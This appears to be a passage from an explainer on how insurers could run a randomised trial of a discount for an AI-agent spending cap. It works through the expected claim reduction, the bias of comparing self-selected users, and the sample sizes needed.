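An insurer could test its influence on safety by offering a discount for one safeguard, such as a spending cap that the agent can't override. A randomly chosen half of its customers would get the offer this year, and the rest would get it next year. Both groups would use the same models at the same time, so a model update shouldn't bias the comparison.

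Suppose the safeguard cuts claims from 1 to 0.5 per 100 deployment years, and the offer raises the share of customers who use the safeguard from 30% to 60%.

1. Without the offer, the average is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.85 claims per 100 deployment years.
2. With the offer, it is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70.
3. The offer therefore reduces claims by 18% (0.15 ÷ 0.85).
4. It led 30% of customers to add the safeguard, so the reduction for those customers is 0.15 ÷ 0.30 = 0.5 claims per 100 deployment years, which is the safeguard's true effect.

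The analyst must compare everyone offered the safeguard, including customers who ignored the offer, with everyone who wasn't. Comparing users of the safeguard with non-users would bring back the problem that safer customers are more likely to choose it. If the safeguard halves claims but its users would have had 30% fewer claims anyway, that comparison would suggest a 65% reduction (1 − 0.7 × 0.5).

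By the earlier formula, an 80% chance of detecting the 18% reduction requires about 460 claims in the group without the offer and 380 in the group with it, or roughly 54,000 deployment years in each group. Few insurers could reach that total alone in one year, but several could run the same trial together. They would learn much sooner whether the discount had changed behaviour, by counting how many customers added the cap. They should also check the agents' logs for unreported losses, in case some customers didn't claim so they could keep their discount.

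Such a trial would show whether a discount makes insured businesses safer, but not whether insurance itself does. To test that, researchers could offer subsidized cover to a random half of a group of uninsured small businesses and compare the harm done by the two halves' AI agents. They would have to measure harm from logs and customer surveys, because the uninsured half would have no policies to claim on.
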